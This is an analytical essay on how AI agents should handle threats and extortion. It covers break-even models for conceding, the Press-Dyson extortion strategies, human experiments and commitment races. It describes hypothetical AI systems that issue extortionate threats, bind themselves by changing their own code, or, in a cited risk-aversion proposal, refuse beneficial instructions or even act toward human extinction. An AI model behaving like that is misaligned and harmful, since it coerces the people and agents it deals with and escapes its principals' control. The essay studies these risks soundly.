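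Carrying out a threat could cause losses much larger than the value of the thing in dispute. In an ordinary fight, a party loses its share of the prize and whatever the fighting destroys, whereas a threatener chooses the harm for its effect on the target. In a small model in Clifton's agenda, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The threatener therefore expects to gain from making the threat whenever it thinks the chance that the target will give in is above two in seven. The target loses 10 when the threatener expects it to give in but the target thinks the threatener is bluffing.

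That loss could be greater than 10 without changing the logic of the model. If an AI system represents people who care about preventing suffering, a threatener has a reason to threaten suffering, and advanced technology might let the threatener carry out the threat on an enormous scale. This is one route to an s-risk, a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond what has existed so far.

How severe a loss is doesn't determine whether it can be reversed. In the flash crash of May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading algorithms amplified the turmoil, but it regained most of that the same day. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it but trusted the system. The damage was far smaller than in the crash, but irreversible. *Multi-Agent Risks from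 Advanced AI* discusses both cases, along with the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which risked a loss both severe and permanent. It was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders could no longer order one, and once triggered it would have left little chance to call off the attack. A war between advanced AI systems would also cause a severe and permanent loss if it killed everyone or left the winner in control for good.

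### A break-even rule

How much worse than a concession does conflict have to be before a system should concede? Suppose a developer must choose one policy for a dispute without knowing what kind of rival the system faces. With probability q, the rival is an aggressor that will take whatever it can get, and yielding to it costs L. Otherwise the rival is fearful, as in the spiral model, and firmness provokes it into a conflict with probability r. That conflict costs C. Assume for now that firmness always deters an aggressor, and that yielding to a fearful rival costs nothing and keeps the peace. The expected loss is then qL from accommodation and (1 − q)rC from firmness, so accommodation is better when

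qL < (1 − q)rC.

Let q = 0.8, L = 10 and r = 0.02. If the loss from conflict is 1,000, accommodation has an expected loss of 8 and firmness has an expected loss of 4, so the system should stand firm. If the loss from conflict is 10,000, the expected loss from firmness rises to 40 and the system should yield. The two policies break even when the loss from conflict is 2,000, which is 200 times L, the loss from yielding.

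That ratio depends heavily on the share of rivals who are aggressors rather than fearful. If the two types are equally common, conflict has to be only 50 times as costly as yielding to justify conceding. If one rival in ten is an aggressor, a ratio of about 6 is enough. A developer who shares Jervis's view that overestimating hostility is the more common error would therefore find conceding justified even if conflict were much less catastrophic.

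The size of L also depends on whose losses count. If A concedes an extra tenth of the computing cluster, A loses 0.1 and B gains 0.1, whereas a lockout fight destroys 0.2 of value. For someone who cares equally about both companies, B's gain cancels A's loss unless B would put the capacity to bad use. The argument for accommodation is therefore stronger from society's point of view than from that of the customer whose property the system would be conceding.

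### When surrender is permanent too

The claim that losses from conceding are smaller and recoverable fits disputes over money or spare computing time. It is much weaker when the concession gives a rival control, because what the rival gains may be impossible to take back. If L is raised from 10 to 1,000 to reflect this, and the loss from conflict stays at 10,000, the expected loss is 800 from yielding and 40 from firmness. Yielding would be better only if the loss from conflict exceeded 200,000.

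The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives an example of what might be at stake, in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands half of the influence over those values. B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. If all of the influence is worth 100 points, A loses 30 of its 50 points by conceding, probably for ever, and all 50 if B triggers the device. The second loss is less than twice the first, far short of 200 times.

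When the prize is the whole future, a catastrophe that merely destroys it cannot be hundreds of times worse than losing most of it. For the loss from conflict to be 200 times the loss from conceding, A would have to lose 6,000 points, or 120 times everything it hoped to get. Only outcomes far worse than nothing, such as mass suffering inflicted to carry out a threat, could cause a loss that large. People who doubt that such outcomes are possible have much less reason to accept the argument for disputes over the whole future. Those who take them seriously still have to consider what an aggressor would do with the influence it won, because that is part of L.

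A smaller concession changes the comparison. If A gives up 1 point to avoid losing 50, it loses 50 times as much from conflict as from yielding, which is the break-even ratio when the two kinds of rival are equally common. The argument therefore gives more support to a disposition with a cap on concessions than to one without. But capping each concession is not enough if a rival can demand another point every week.

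Permanence also matters because of what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to change course when better information arrives. Suppose the loss of 10 from yielding to an aggressor builds up at 1 a year over ten years. If A learns after one year what its rival is like and can then stand firm, it loses only 1. The expected loss from yielding falls from 8 to 0.8, and accommodation becomes the better policy once the loss from conflict exceeds 200 instead of 2,000. This threshold falls because A can correct the mistake of yielding, even though conflict is as severe as before.

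This benefit disappears if A learns nothing during the year or cannot act on what it learns. When a concession would make the rival stronger, as Finland feared in 1939, refusing may preserve more options, since a party that refuses this year can usually still concede next year. Option value is a reason to choose whichever policy is easier to undo, which is often accommodation in a dispute over money and firmness in a dispute over power.

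A disposition can itself be hard to undo. The Center's agenda warns that early AI systems or their developers could lock out better ways of bargaining by making hasty commitments or by adopting rules that seemed sensible at the time. For example, a developer might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, no one would be left to approve a change, and the system could never adopt a goal designed to make threats less harmful, even if that would have helped. A strong and permanent tendency to yield could close off options in the same way, which is a reason to keep it adjustable while people are still learning what rivals are like.

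### When firmness does not always deter

Some aggressors fight even when they meet resistance. Let d be the chance that firmness deters an aggressor, and suppose that the system otherwise ends up in a conflict with a loss of C. The expected loss from firmness is now q(1 − d)C + (1 − q)rC. In the table, the chance that the rival is an aggressor (q) stays at 0.8, and the chance that firmness provokes a fearful rival (r) stays at 0.02.

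| Loss from yielding (L) | Cost of conflict (C) | Chance that firmness deters (d) | Expected loss from accommodation | Expected loss from firmness | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100% | 8 | 4 | Firmness |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100% | 8 | 40 | Accommodation |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 800 | 40 | Firmness |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99% | 8 | 12 | Accommodation |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 800 | 840 | Accommodation |

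A deterrence failure rate of one in a hundred is enough to reverse the result in the first row. A rate of one in ten reverses it even when surrender is permanent and carries a loss of 1,000. In the dispute over the successor's values, the same one-in-ten rate lowers the required ratio from 200 to about 9.5, so A's loss from conflict would have to be roughly six times its whole share. Conflict would still have to be worse for A than getting nothing, but by much less than at a ratio of 200.

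Accommodation can fail as well, as in the deterrence model. Let a be the chance that yielding to an aggressor leads to a conflict later anyway, on top of the original loss. Accommodation is then better when

qL < [q(1 − d − a) + (1 − q)r]C.

If the expression in square brackets is negative, the system should never yield, however terrible the conflict would be. With q = 0.8, r = 0.02 and d = 0.99, the expression is negative when a exceeds 1.5 per cent. If firmness always deters, that threshold falls to 0.5 per cent.

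The most serious difficulty for the argument is that the prospect of a very large catastrophe gives a developer a strong reason to adopt whichever policy is less likely to cause it, but no reason to assume that yielding is the safer policy. As C grows, the loss from conceding matters less, until the only remaining question is which policy leads to fewer conflicts. The spiral and deterrence models disagree about the answer. The value of a also depends on whether a reputation for yielding attracts further threats, which is the core of the objection about extortion.

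### From a single decision to a disposition

The break-even rule covers one dispute, but a trained disposition may apply to thousands. In the original example, firmness starts a conflict in 0.4 per cent of disputes. Over 1,000 independent disputes, the chance of at least one conflict is about 98 per cent. A small risk in each dispute therefore becomes close to certain for a widely deployed system, and if the conflict is irreversible, there may be no later disputes.

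Losses from concessions also accumulate. Yielding in 1,000 disputes, at an expected loss of 8 each, loses 8,000. If a conflict would cause a loss of 10,000 and can happen only once, standing firm in all 1,000 has an expected loss of about 9,800. Accommodation still has the lower expected loss, but the gap is proportionally much smaller than in a single dispute, where the losses are 8 and 40. In practice the disputes would also differ in size, and few would carry any risk of permanent disaster. A developer could therefore have the system yield readily only where escalation might be irreversible, and bargain normally over server time.

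A developer can use the large number C to decide how a system should behave, or can train the system itself to be that averse to catastrophe. In Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AI, Thornley and MacAskill warn about the second option. They imagine a risk-averse AI that values only human welfare. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it also slightly raised the chance of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. They advise companies not to combine the kind of risk aversion they prefer with unconstrained welfare maximisation, and they think it better suits a system that follows instructions within set limits. The same concern applies to a system trained to avoid conflict almost regardless of the consequences. It could decide that the safest way to do so was to disarm every potential rival, a motive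 that a bounded habit of conceding does not create.

### Who defends which conclusion

Several writers clearly defend the premises about conflict, but it is harder to find one who concludes that AI systems should yield. Clifton's essay recommends that AI systems reason more cautiously about commitments and that developers remove training conditions that encourage spite. He wants early systems to start with bargaining habits good enough to keep them from locking in catastrophic commitments. A system could do all of this without accepting a worse deal than it could get.

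His 2020 agenda is more explicit about its goal, defining peaceful bargaining strategies as ones that avoid destructive conflict and that rational agents prefer to strategies that lead to it. An agent would adopt such a strategy out of self-interest, without the sacrifice that a conflict-averse disposition involves.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* comes closer to recommending that AI systems lean toward cooperation, though it supports measured firmness as much as restraint. It reports that agents in simulated social dilemmas cooperated more when researchers made them care more about future rewards or dislike unequal outcomes, and it suggests reducing vengefulness and the tendency to see every interaction as win-or-lose. But it also calls willingness to punish defectors critical to cooperation in many contexts, and argues that carefully calibrated punishment would serve this purpose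 better than vengefulness. It warns that others can exploit an agent that is inflexibly committed to cooperating, and it recommends designing AI systems so that they are not susceptible to coercion.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda differs most clearly from accommodation. It concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents interact that leave every principal at least as well off however the original interaction would have gone. For example, two systems might agree that if their talks fail, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The Center favours changes that leave each side's demands unchanged, whereas the argument for accommodation proposes systematically lowering a system's demands. The Center's reason is that higher demands could make conflict more likely and lower demands could make a party easier to exploit.

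Thornley and MacAskill want to build in a preference for settlement between a misaligned AI and the people who made it, so the misaligned AI is the party that gives way. They also consider that outsiders might try to hire such an AI away, and say that it would care more about how credible an offer is than how large it is. They do not argue that an AI acting for a person or a company should give in when another AI threatens it.

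Anyone who defends that stronger claim therefore has to go beyond this work, and some of its proposals weaken the case for yielding. That case is strongest when the cost of conflict, C, is very large, and measures such as the simulated war aim to reduce C. In the original example, cutting C from 10,000 to 1,000 makes firmness the better policy again. Accommodation is then mainly a fallback for disputes in which the parties have no reliable way to limit the damage.

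## The objection that accommodation rewards extortion

Even when accommodation is only a fallback, rivals who know that a system will make concessions to avoid a fight can gain by threatening one. The break-even rule treated the share of aggressors among a system's rivals as fixed, but critics argue that a habit of yielding raises it. A company whose AI agent hands over computing capacity whenever someone threatens its backups may soon receive threats from rivals that would otherwise have left it alone.

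An agent could avoid rewarding extortion by refusing to give in to it. This works only if the agent can tell extortion from ordinary bargaining, and if the people or systems making threats stop once threats no longer benefit them.

### Threats, warnings and offers

A shop that says it will match a competitor's price cut is giving a warning, because it would want to match the cut anyway. A driver who says he will ram any car that does not give way is making a threat in the narrower sense that matters here, because he would have no reason to ram the car either before or after the other driver refuses. The economist Schelling (1956) drew this distinction in *An Essay on Bargaining*.

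The driver benefits only if others believe him, so he has to give himself a visible reason to follow through. Schelling's suggestions include staking one's reputation, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. An AI agent whose instructions nobody can change in time could fill that role. If the commitment is convincing enough, the threatener never has to act on it.

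Offers of trade also come with an "or else", because a seller who doesn't get the price he wants will walk away. Stuart Armstrong's post *extortion and trade negotiations* separates the two by comparing each outcome with a default, which is what happens if nobody makes a threat. On his account, a threat is extortion when four conditions hold:

- The threatener likes the target's surrender better than any other outcome.
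- The target likes surrender less than the default.
- The threatener would rather keep the default, or back down, than carry out the threat.
- The target is worse off if the threatener carries out the threat than it would have been under the default.

The last condition separates extortion from ordinary bargaining. If a sale falls through, buyer and seller are back where they started, but if A refuses when B's agent threatens to wipe A's backups, as in the earlier example, A ends up worse off than if B's agent had never made contact. Extortion in this sense need not be unjust. Armstrong points out that many boycotts by the American civil rights movement would qualify, depending on what is taken as the default.

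### Disputed baselines

This definition is clear only if the default is clear. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay has compared the target's situation with a baseline of this kind. Nozick's baseline was the normal course of events, so a proposal counts as a threat if it makes an action's consequences worse than they would normally have been. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they normally are, but is making a poorer offer, not a threat.

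Nozick discussed a slave whose owner beats him every day and then proposes to skip a beating in exchange for a favour. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is an ordinary day, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to behave. Nozick used whichever baseline the slave would prefer, and critics objected that this makes the classification depend on one person's wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports that Alan Wertheimer accepted several baselines and thought the right choice depends on what is at issue.

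Parties to political disputes also disagree about what the default is. In Armstrong's account of the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default. The Soviet government's default was that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. When a company in a declining industry wants to cut pay, its union points to a long-standing policy of decent wages, and the managers reply that the normal state of a company is to make a profit. Much of the arguing in such negotiations is an attempt to change the default.

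The same quarrel could arise over the computing cluster. Suppose B has used 60 per cent of the spare capacity for a year, the contract does not mention spare capacity, and A's agent threatens to block B's jobs unless B accepts an even split. If current use is the default, A is trying to extort a tenth of the spare capacity. If an even split is the default, B has been taking part of A's share, and A is trying to get it back. Two agents that refuse to yield to extortion could fight over this, each believing the other had started it.

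A designer might avoid the moral question by asking whether A would gain from a reputation for refusing. A would gain from being known never to pay to protect its backups, because B's agent would then have had no reason to threaten them. But if everyone had known that A never buys extra capacity, sellers would have gone elsewhere and A would have lost some good deals. This test works well in clear cases but is harder to apply when nobody knows what the other party would have done if it had expected a refusal.

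A rule against yielding to threats would also cover some threats that most people want an AI system to heed, such as legal penalties. A company might gain if regulators knew that no fine would change its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually think state coercion is justified because it prevents private violence and holds people to their agreements. The rule therefore needs an exception for legitimate penalties, and somebody has to decide which penalties are legitimate.

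### A model of threats and yielding

Suppose that the target can recognise extortion. A threatener gains 10 if the target yields. Setting up the threat costs it 1, and carrying it out costs it another 5. It has committed itself to carrying out the threat if the target refuses, so it never bluffs. If the target yields with probability y, the threatener's expected profit is

10y − 5(1 − y) − 1 = 15y − 6,

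which is positive only when y is above 0.4.

The target loses 10 if it yields and 1,000 if the threatener carries out the threat. If it yields with probability y, its expected loss per threat is 1,000 − 990y. Suppose also that 5 per cent of potential threateners make the threat whatever they expect the target to do, and the rest make it only when they expect to gain from it.

| Probability of yielding | Who makes threats | Target's expected loss per potential threatener |
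|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50 |
| Just below 0.4 | 5% | About 30 |
| Just above 0.4 | Everyone | About 604 |
| 0.9 | Everyone | 109 |
| 1 | Everyone | 10 |

Partial accommodation does worst here. A target that yields half the time is profitable enough to attract every threatener, and it then suffers the consequences of refusing half of them. Once the target yields more than 40 per cent of the time, it has to yield about 96 per cent of the time to do better than if it always refused, and about 98 per cent of the time to do better than if it yielded just under 40 per cent of the time.

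Training rarely produces anything that reliable. In the earlier experiments on risk aversion, even the best training method failed in about a third of cases. A system trained to yield that still refused a third of threats would lose about 340 per potential threatener, nearly seven times as much as one that always refused.

Yielding with probability just below 0.4 beats full refusal because only the 5 per cent who would make threats anyway still do so, and yielding to one of them saves 990. However, this depends on threateners knowing the probability accurately. If they overestimate it slightly, they all make threats, and the target's loss rises about twentyfold. A cautious target could yield 30 per cent of the time to allow for such errors, which raises its expected loss only from about 30 to 35.

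So far, full yielding does best in the model because it loses only 10, while a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 50. The objection therefore depends on how a reputation for yielding affects the number of demands. A threatener that has collected once can come back, and others may hear about it. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on preventing s-risks, argues for this reason that giving in can lose far more than the sum demanded.

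If a known yielder faces n demands while other targets face one, full yielding loses 10n. This is worse than the policy just below 0.4 once n exceeds 3, and worse than full refusal once n exceeds 5. A company that pays off the same rival every month would pass both thresholds within half a year.

### What the result depends on

Whether yielding or refusing is better depends on four quantities. Always refusing loses the share of threateners who ignore incentives multiplied by the harm each does, here 0.05 × 1,000, or 50. Always yielding loses the number of demands multiplied by the size of each. If only 1 per cent of threateners ignore incentives, refusal loses 10 and is better as soon as yielding attracts any extra demands. If carrying out the threat instead does 10,000 of harm, refusal loses 500 and is better only if a yielder faces more than 50 times as many demands as anyone else.

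The argument from catastrophe still applies to extortion, because when the threatened harm is vast, even a few threateners who ignore incentives can make refusal a more dangerous policy than yielding. Nobody has good estimates of how common such threateners would be among advanced AI systems, or of how many demands a reputation for yielding would attract.

A less realistic assumption, that each demand is fixed at 10, favors yielding. A threatener that knows its target will always choose the smaller loss can demand 999. An agent that always yields then loses almost as much as if the threat had been carried out, and it is certain to lose that much to every threatener. This is another reason to cap concessions, both in each dispute and in total, though rivals that learn the cap will tend to demand exactly that much.

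Any target that mostly refuses benefits when threateners lose more by carrying out their threats. If the threatener loses 20 instead of 5, threats are worthwhile only when the target yields more than 70 per cent of the time. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example with a counterthreat. Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can press a button that destroys $10,000 of his money at a cost of $500 to herself. Her threat is worthwhile if Bob yields more than a third of the time. If Bob is certain to respond by destroying $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500, and the threshold rises to about 71 per cent. But Bob also loses more if Alice goes ahead anyway.

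The number of parties also matters. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong compares one target facing many threateners with one threatener facing many targets. A government that many terrorist groups might try to extort has a strong reason to refuse, because paying one group encourages the others. If one threatener has twenty targets, it has a strong reason to punish one that refuses, because the other nineteen are watching.

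With the model's numbers, suppose the threatener sets up threats against all twenty targets and only one refuses. The threatener collects 190, spends 20 on setting up the threats and 5 on carrying one out, and makes a profit of 165. The target that refused loses 1,000 without deterring anyone. The threatener's profit falls to zero only when twelve targets refuse.

Twelve companies might find it hard to refuse extortion demands together. If they all use the same AI model, they could do so without any agreement among themselves, because the developer has already chosen how the model responds. This is an advantage of building refusal into a widely used system, but if the developer builds in yielding instead, all of its customers become easy targets at once.

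### Extortion without an explicit threat

A player can also extort another through its pattern of behaviour alone. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used the same payoffs as the earlier examples, so mutual defection earns each player 1. The extorter chooses its moves at random, with probabilities that depend only on what both players did in the previous round. It sets these probabilities so that, over a long game,

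extorter's average − 1 = χ × (target's average − 1),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. The equation holds whatever the target does.

In their example with a factor of 3, the extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the target defected, 7/26 after only the extorter defected, and 0 after mutual defection. A target that always cooperates averages about 1.91 per round, while the extorter averages about 3.73. A target that always defects ends up with 1. Any increase in the target's score raises the extorter's surplus by three times as much, so a target that cares only about its own score does best by always cooperating.

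The result is most troubling for a target that adjusts its play to improve its score without considering that the extorter might also adjust. Press and Dyson say the extorter can leave its strategy running unattended against such a learner. A target that does consider this is in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes an unequal division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with less. The target can defect for a while in the hope that the extorter will settle for a smaller factor, but if the extorter is not adjusting its strategy, the target lowers its own score for no gain.

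But extorters do badly against each other. Two of them soon settle into mutual defection and get 1 point each. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, concluded that this stops extortion from taking over a large population in which players copy successful strategies. Extortion can still persist, though. With the payoffs above, a population of only extorters and unconditional cooperators settles at four-ninths extorters, and everyone averages about 2.5 points instead of 3. Unconditional cooperators cannot drive extorters out, as critics of accommodation would predict.

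Players that forgive but still punish defection can replace extortionists in a population. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated populations of 100 players that began with extortion. The populations moved toward generous strategies closely related to generous tit-for-tat. When players could use any strategy based only on the previous round, the population spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

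The exception in both papers is very small populations, where a player can succeed by outscoring its few rivals even if everyone does poorly. In the simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, extortion lost its advantage once there were more than about ten players. If a handful of developers choose the dispositions of millions of AI agents, the number of competing strategies could be small enough for extortion to survive.

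Extortion also did better when the two sides came from separate populations that adapted at different speeds. The researchers modelled a host species and the microbes living in it. When the microbes adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually learned to extort them and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. The slower side won because it stuck to its demands while the faster side adjusted to them. An AI system that learns from every dispute could be at the same disadvantage against a rival with a fixed strategy, unless something limits how much it can learn to concede.

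### How people respond to extortion

People do not simply give in to extortion. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 biology students at two German universities each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students were not told what their opponent was or how long the game would last. Each player earned 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected, while a player who defected alone earned 50 cents. The program's strategy was strongly extortionate, mildly extortionate, mildly generous or strongly generous. Against all four, a student could earn the most by always cooperating.

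The students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent against the generous ones. Both extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs did:

| Program's strategy | Number of students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | 20.8 cents |
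| Mildly generous | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strongly generous | 16 | 23.7 cents |

Overall, the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing generous programs.

Students lost money by resisting the strongly extortionate program. Cooperating 10 per cent less cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. A student who always cooperated could have expected to earn about 19 cents a round, and the program would have earned about 37. The students instead averaged about 13 cents and limited the program to 19.2. More than half of all the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

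The students therefore made extortion unprofitable by giving up money. An agent that only maximises its own score would not do this against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, and an agent trained to avoid conflict might be even less willing to. If AI systems replace people in negotiations, extorters may no longer face opponents who punish them, unless developers make those systems similarly willing to refuse unfair treatment.

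The sums were small, and the program could not learn or impose a worse outcome. Other experiments suggest that resistance weakens when the extorter has a structural advantage. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, powerful players who extorted their partners averaged 27.1 cents, while their partners averaged 16.1. When the powerful player did not extort, both averaged 22.1. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people often tried to extort one another but succeeded only in games where giving in to extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts just destroyed cooperation.

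People may also prefer to have an extorter on their own side. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes groups that voted for representatives who got other groups to contribute while contributing less themselves. Companies might choose their AI agents in the same way, so even customers who dislike being threatened could increase the number of systems that make threats.

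### The policy of never yielding

If extortion is worthwhile only because some targets yield, the simplest response is for an agent never to yield. In the model, this removes 95 per cent of threats. The agent doesn't need to estimate how often threateners think it will give in, and they gain nothing by demanding more. Rivals can also understand this more easily than a rule of yielding 30 per cent of the time.

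A rule against giving in to threats is hard to keep once a threat has arrived. By then the agent might, for example, lose 10 by paying or 1,000 by refusing, and refusing can no longer prevent the threat. The benefit came earlier, from the threats that others never made because they expected a refusal. So the agent has to bind itself in advance and make the commitment visible. Governments do this when they announce that they will not pay ransoms, because an official who later pays will damage the government's credibility. Schelling stressed that appearing stubborn does no good after the threatener has already committed itself.

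The threatener can also commit itself in advance. If both parties can read each other's source code, a threatener that sees the target will never yield has no reason to make a threat, but a target that sees the threatener will go ahead with the threat regardless has a reason to yield. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, neither outcome is more natural than the other. Better prediction might therefore help either side, and never yielding works only if the threatener treats the target's policy as fixed and adapts to it.

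In the model, the refuser loses 50 because of threateners that ignore incentives. Some may be spiteful or vengeful. Others may have misjudged the target and committed before learning that it would refuse. A threatener with a large audience may want a refusal so that it can make an example of the target. A third party may also be paying the threatener to win. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players could earn a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners. The partners punished extortion by defecting, and without the bonus the extorters would have earned less than generous players did. With the bonus, extortion was profitable, and the extorters did not become more cooperative.

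Refusal does not deter such threateners, and they carry out the harm. If an agent could recognise them reliably and yield only to them, it would lose 10 in 5 per cent of cases, an average of 0.5 per potential threatener instead of 50. But this exception would give calculating threateners a reason to appear irrational. Schelling's example is a man who knocks on a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. An exception can work only if it rests on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a record of carrying out threats at great loss to oneself and with nothing to gain.

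A ban on yielding also makes mistakes about the baseline more dangerous. An agent that treats every hard bargain as extortion will refuse deals it should have taken, even when the other side is acting out of fear rather than greed. If B's agent has prepared its lockout script only out of fear, as in the spiral model, a commitment by A's agent never to yield gives B's agent another reason to strike first.

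Never yielding is therefore a good default for small, repeated threats from parties that respond to incentives, since each refusal risks little and influences many later decisions. The case for refusing is weaker when the threat is a single one of catastrophic harm, especially from a party that may not be weighing incentives at all. However, a rival that knows this has a reason to make its threats catastrophic. An agent can make this problem less severe by refusing unfair offers only with some probability, or by adopting a surrogate goal that draws threats toward something harmless, but it must still decide what to do if a serious threat comes.

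### Commitment races

When committing first is an advantage, both sides have a reason to hurry. Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" fixes the price of a house, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". If the two bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. They are then bound to incompatible prices and cannot make a sale, even though many prices would have suited them both.

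*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applied this idea to advanced AI. It considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether their options result from someone's earlier malice. These agents make threats when they expect the target to give in without retaliating. They also give in to credible threats, unless they care enough about their reputation. Each therefore gains by committing before the other does. The order depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, rather than on clock time. An agent that deduces a rival's commitment may have to adapt to it even if the two have never met.

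Knowing less can be an advantage. Schelling noted that a party known to be unable to receive messages can commit itself safely, since nobody can deter it by announcing a commitment first. An AI system that predicts its rivals well may have to adapt to the demands of a rival that understands less. Some agents would then have a reason to commit before thinking carefully about what to demand.

The earlier case of two systems that can each commit to demanding 60 per cent of a prize shows how strong the temptation is. If only one commits, it gets 60 per cent and the other gets 40. If both wait, they split the prize evenly. If both commit, they fight and get nothing. Committing is better for either system if it thinks the chance that the other has already committed is below 20 per cent. If each commits exactly 20 per cent of the time, they fight in 4 per cent of disputes.

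Schelling saw that the risk of incompatible commitments can discourage people from making commitments. A more destructive fight would discourage them further, but not if both sides are overconfident, as in the game of chicken.

*The Commitment Races problem* describes how this could happen between agents that only want to protect themselves. Two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and are locked into a war.

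The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable definitions of a fair division, but they can differ a lot. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing capacity and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because A could have hoped for 100 and B for only 50. If A's agent has bound itself to punish any offer below 67, and B's agent any offer below 50, they need 117 units to avoid a fight but have only 100.

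Kokotajlo considers the objection that systems clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this problem. He replies that they would be weighing the value of further thought against the advantage of committing early, so they might commit before they were wise enough to see it. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI system could bind itself simply by changing its own code, that it might be harder to retaliate against, and that a bad reputation might matter less to it. He does not say that disastrous commitments are the likely outcome, and he is not certain that the problem is large.

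The argument is weakest where agents meet repeatedly and can revise their promises, because they can recover from an early mistake. It is stronger where a system can permanently change itself before it knows who its rivals are. A developer that builds in a permanent rule never to yield to extortion, and defines extortion broadly, makes such a change for the system. A permanent rule of yielding avoids the resulting fight, but only by letting the other side choose the terms.

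A narrower commitment is less likely to conflict with another agent's. In the capacity dispute, each agent could bind itself to refuse only offers that are unfair to it under both definitions. A's agent would then insist on at least 50 units and B's on at least 33. That leaves 17 units to bargain over, and either agent could still refuse if the other demanded 80.

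## Ways to avoid destructive conflict without giving in to threats

Narrower commitments leave fewer disputes that two agents cannot settle, but A's agent still needs a way to respond if B's agent demands 80 of the 100 units anyway. Conceding would make such demands profitable, and refusing risks a fight. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the damage from failed bargaining without rewarding whoever makes the threat. An agent can refuse unfair offers only some of the time, draw threats toward something harmless, agree in advance on a less destructive substitute for a fight, or trade private information under binding limits on its use. The proposals with the strongest guarantees also require each side to verify the most about the other.

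### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Suppose two agents can divide 12 units. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. The responder thinks 6 each is fair, but the proposer offers 4 and keeps 8. A responder that always accepts 4 will rarely get a better offer, while one that always rejects it gets nothing from a proposer who refuses to offer more.

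The responder can instead accept the unfair offer with a set probability p. The proposer then expects 8p from the unfair offer and a certain 6 from a fair one, so it gains nothing by being unfair as long as p is below 75 per cent. A responder that accepts just under 75 per cent of the time still averages almost 3 from such offers. In general, if the proposer tries to keep d units, where d is more than 6, the responder accepts with a probability just below 6/d. For example, if the proposer tries to keep 10 and offers 2, the responder accepts just under 60 per cent of the time.

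This rule also works when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, A's agent claimed 67 of 100 units and B's agent thought 50 was fair. If B's agent follows the probabilistic rule, it accepts A's demand just under 75 per cent of the time instead of always fighting, because 50/67 is about 0.75.

The drawback is that bargaining breaks down in just over a quarter of these cases. When a breakdown also harms the proposer, the responder can safely refuse less often. If the proposer loses an extra c whenever talks fail, the highest safe acceptance rate rises to (6 + c)/(8 + c). With c = 100, it is about 98 per cent, and talks fail less than 2 per cent of the time.

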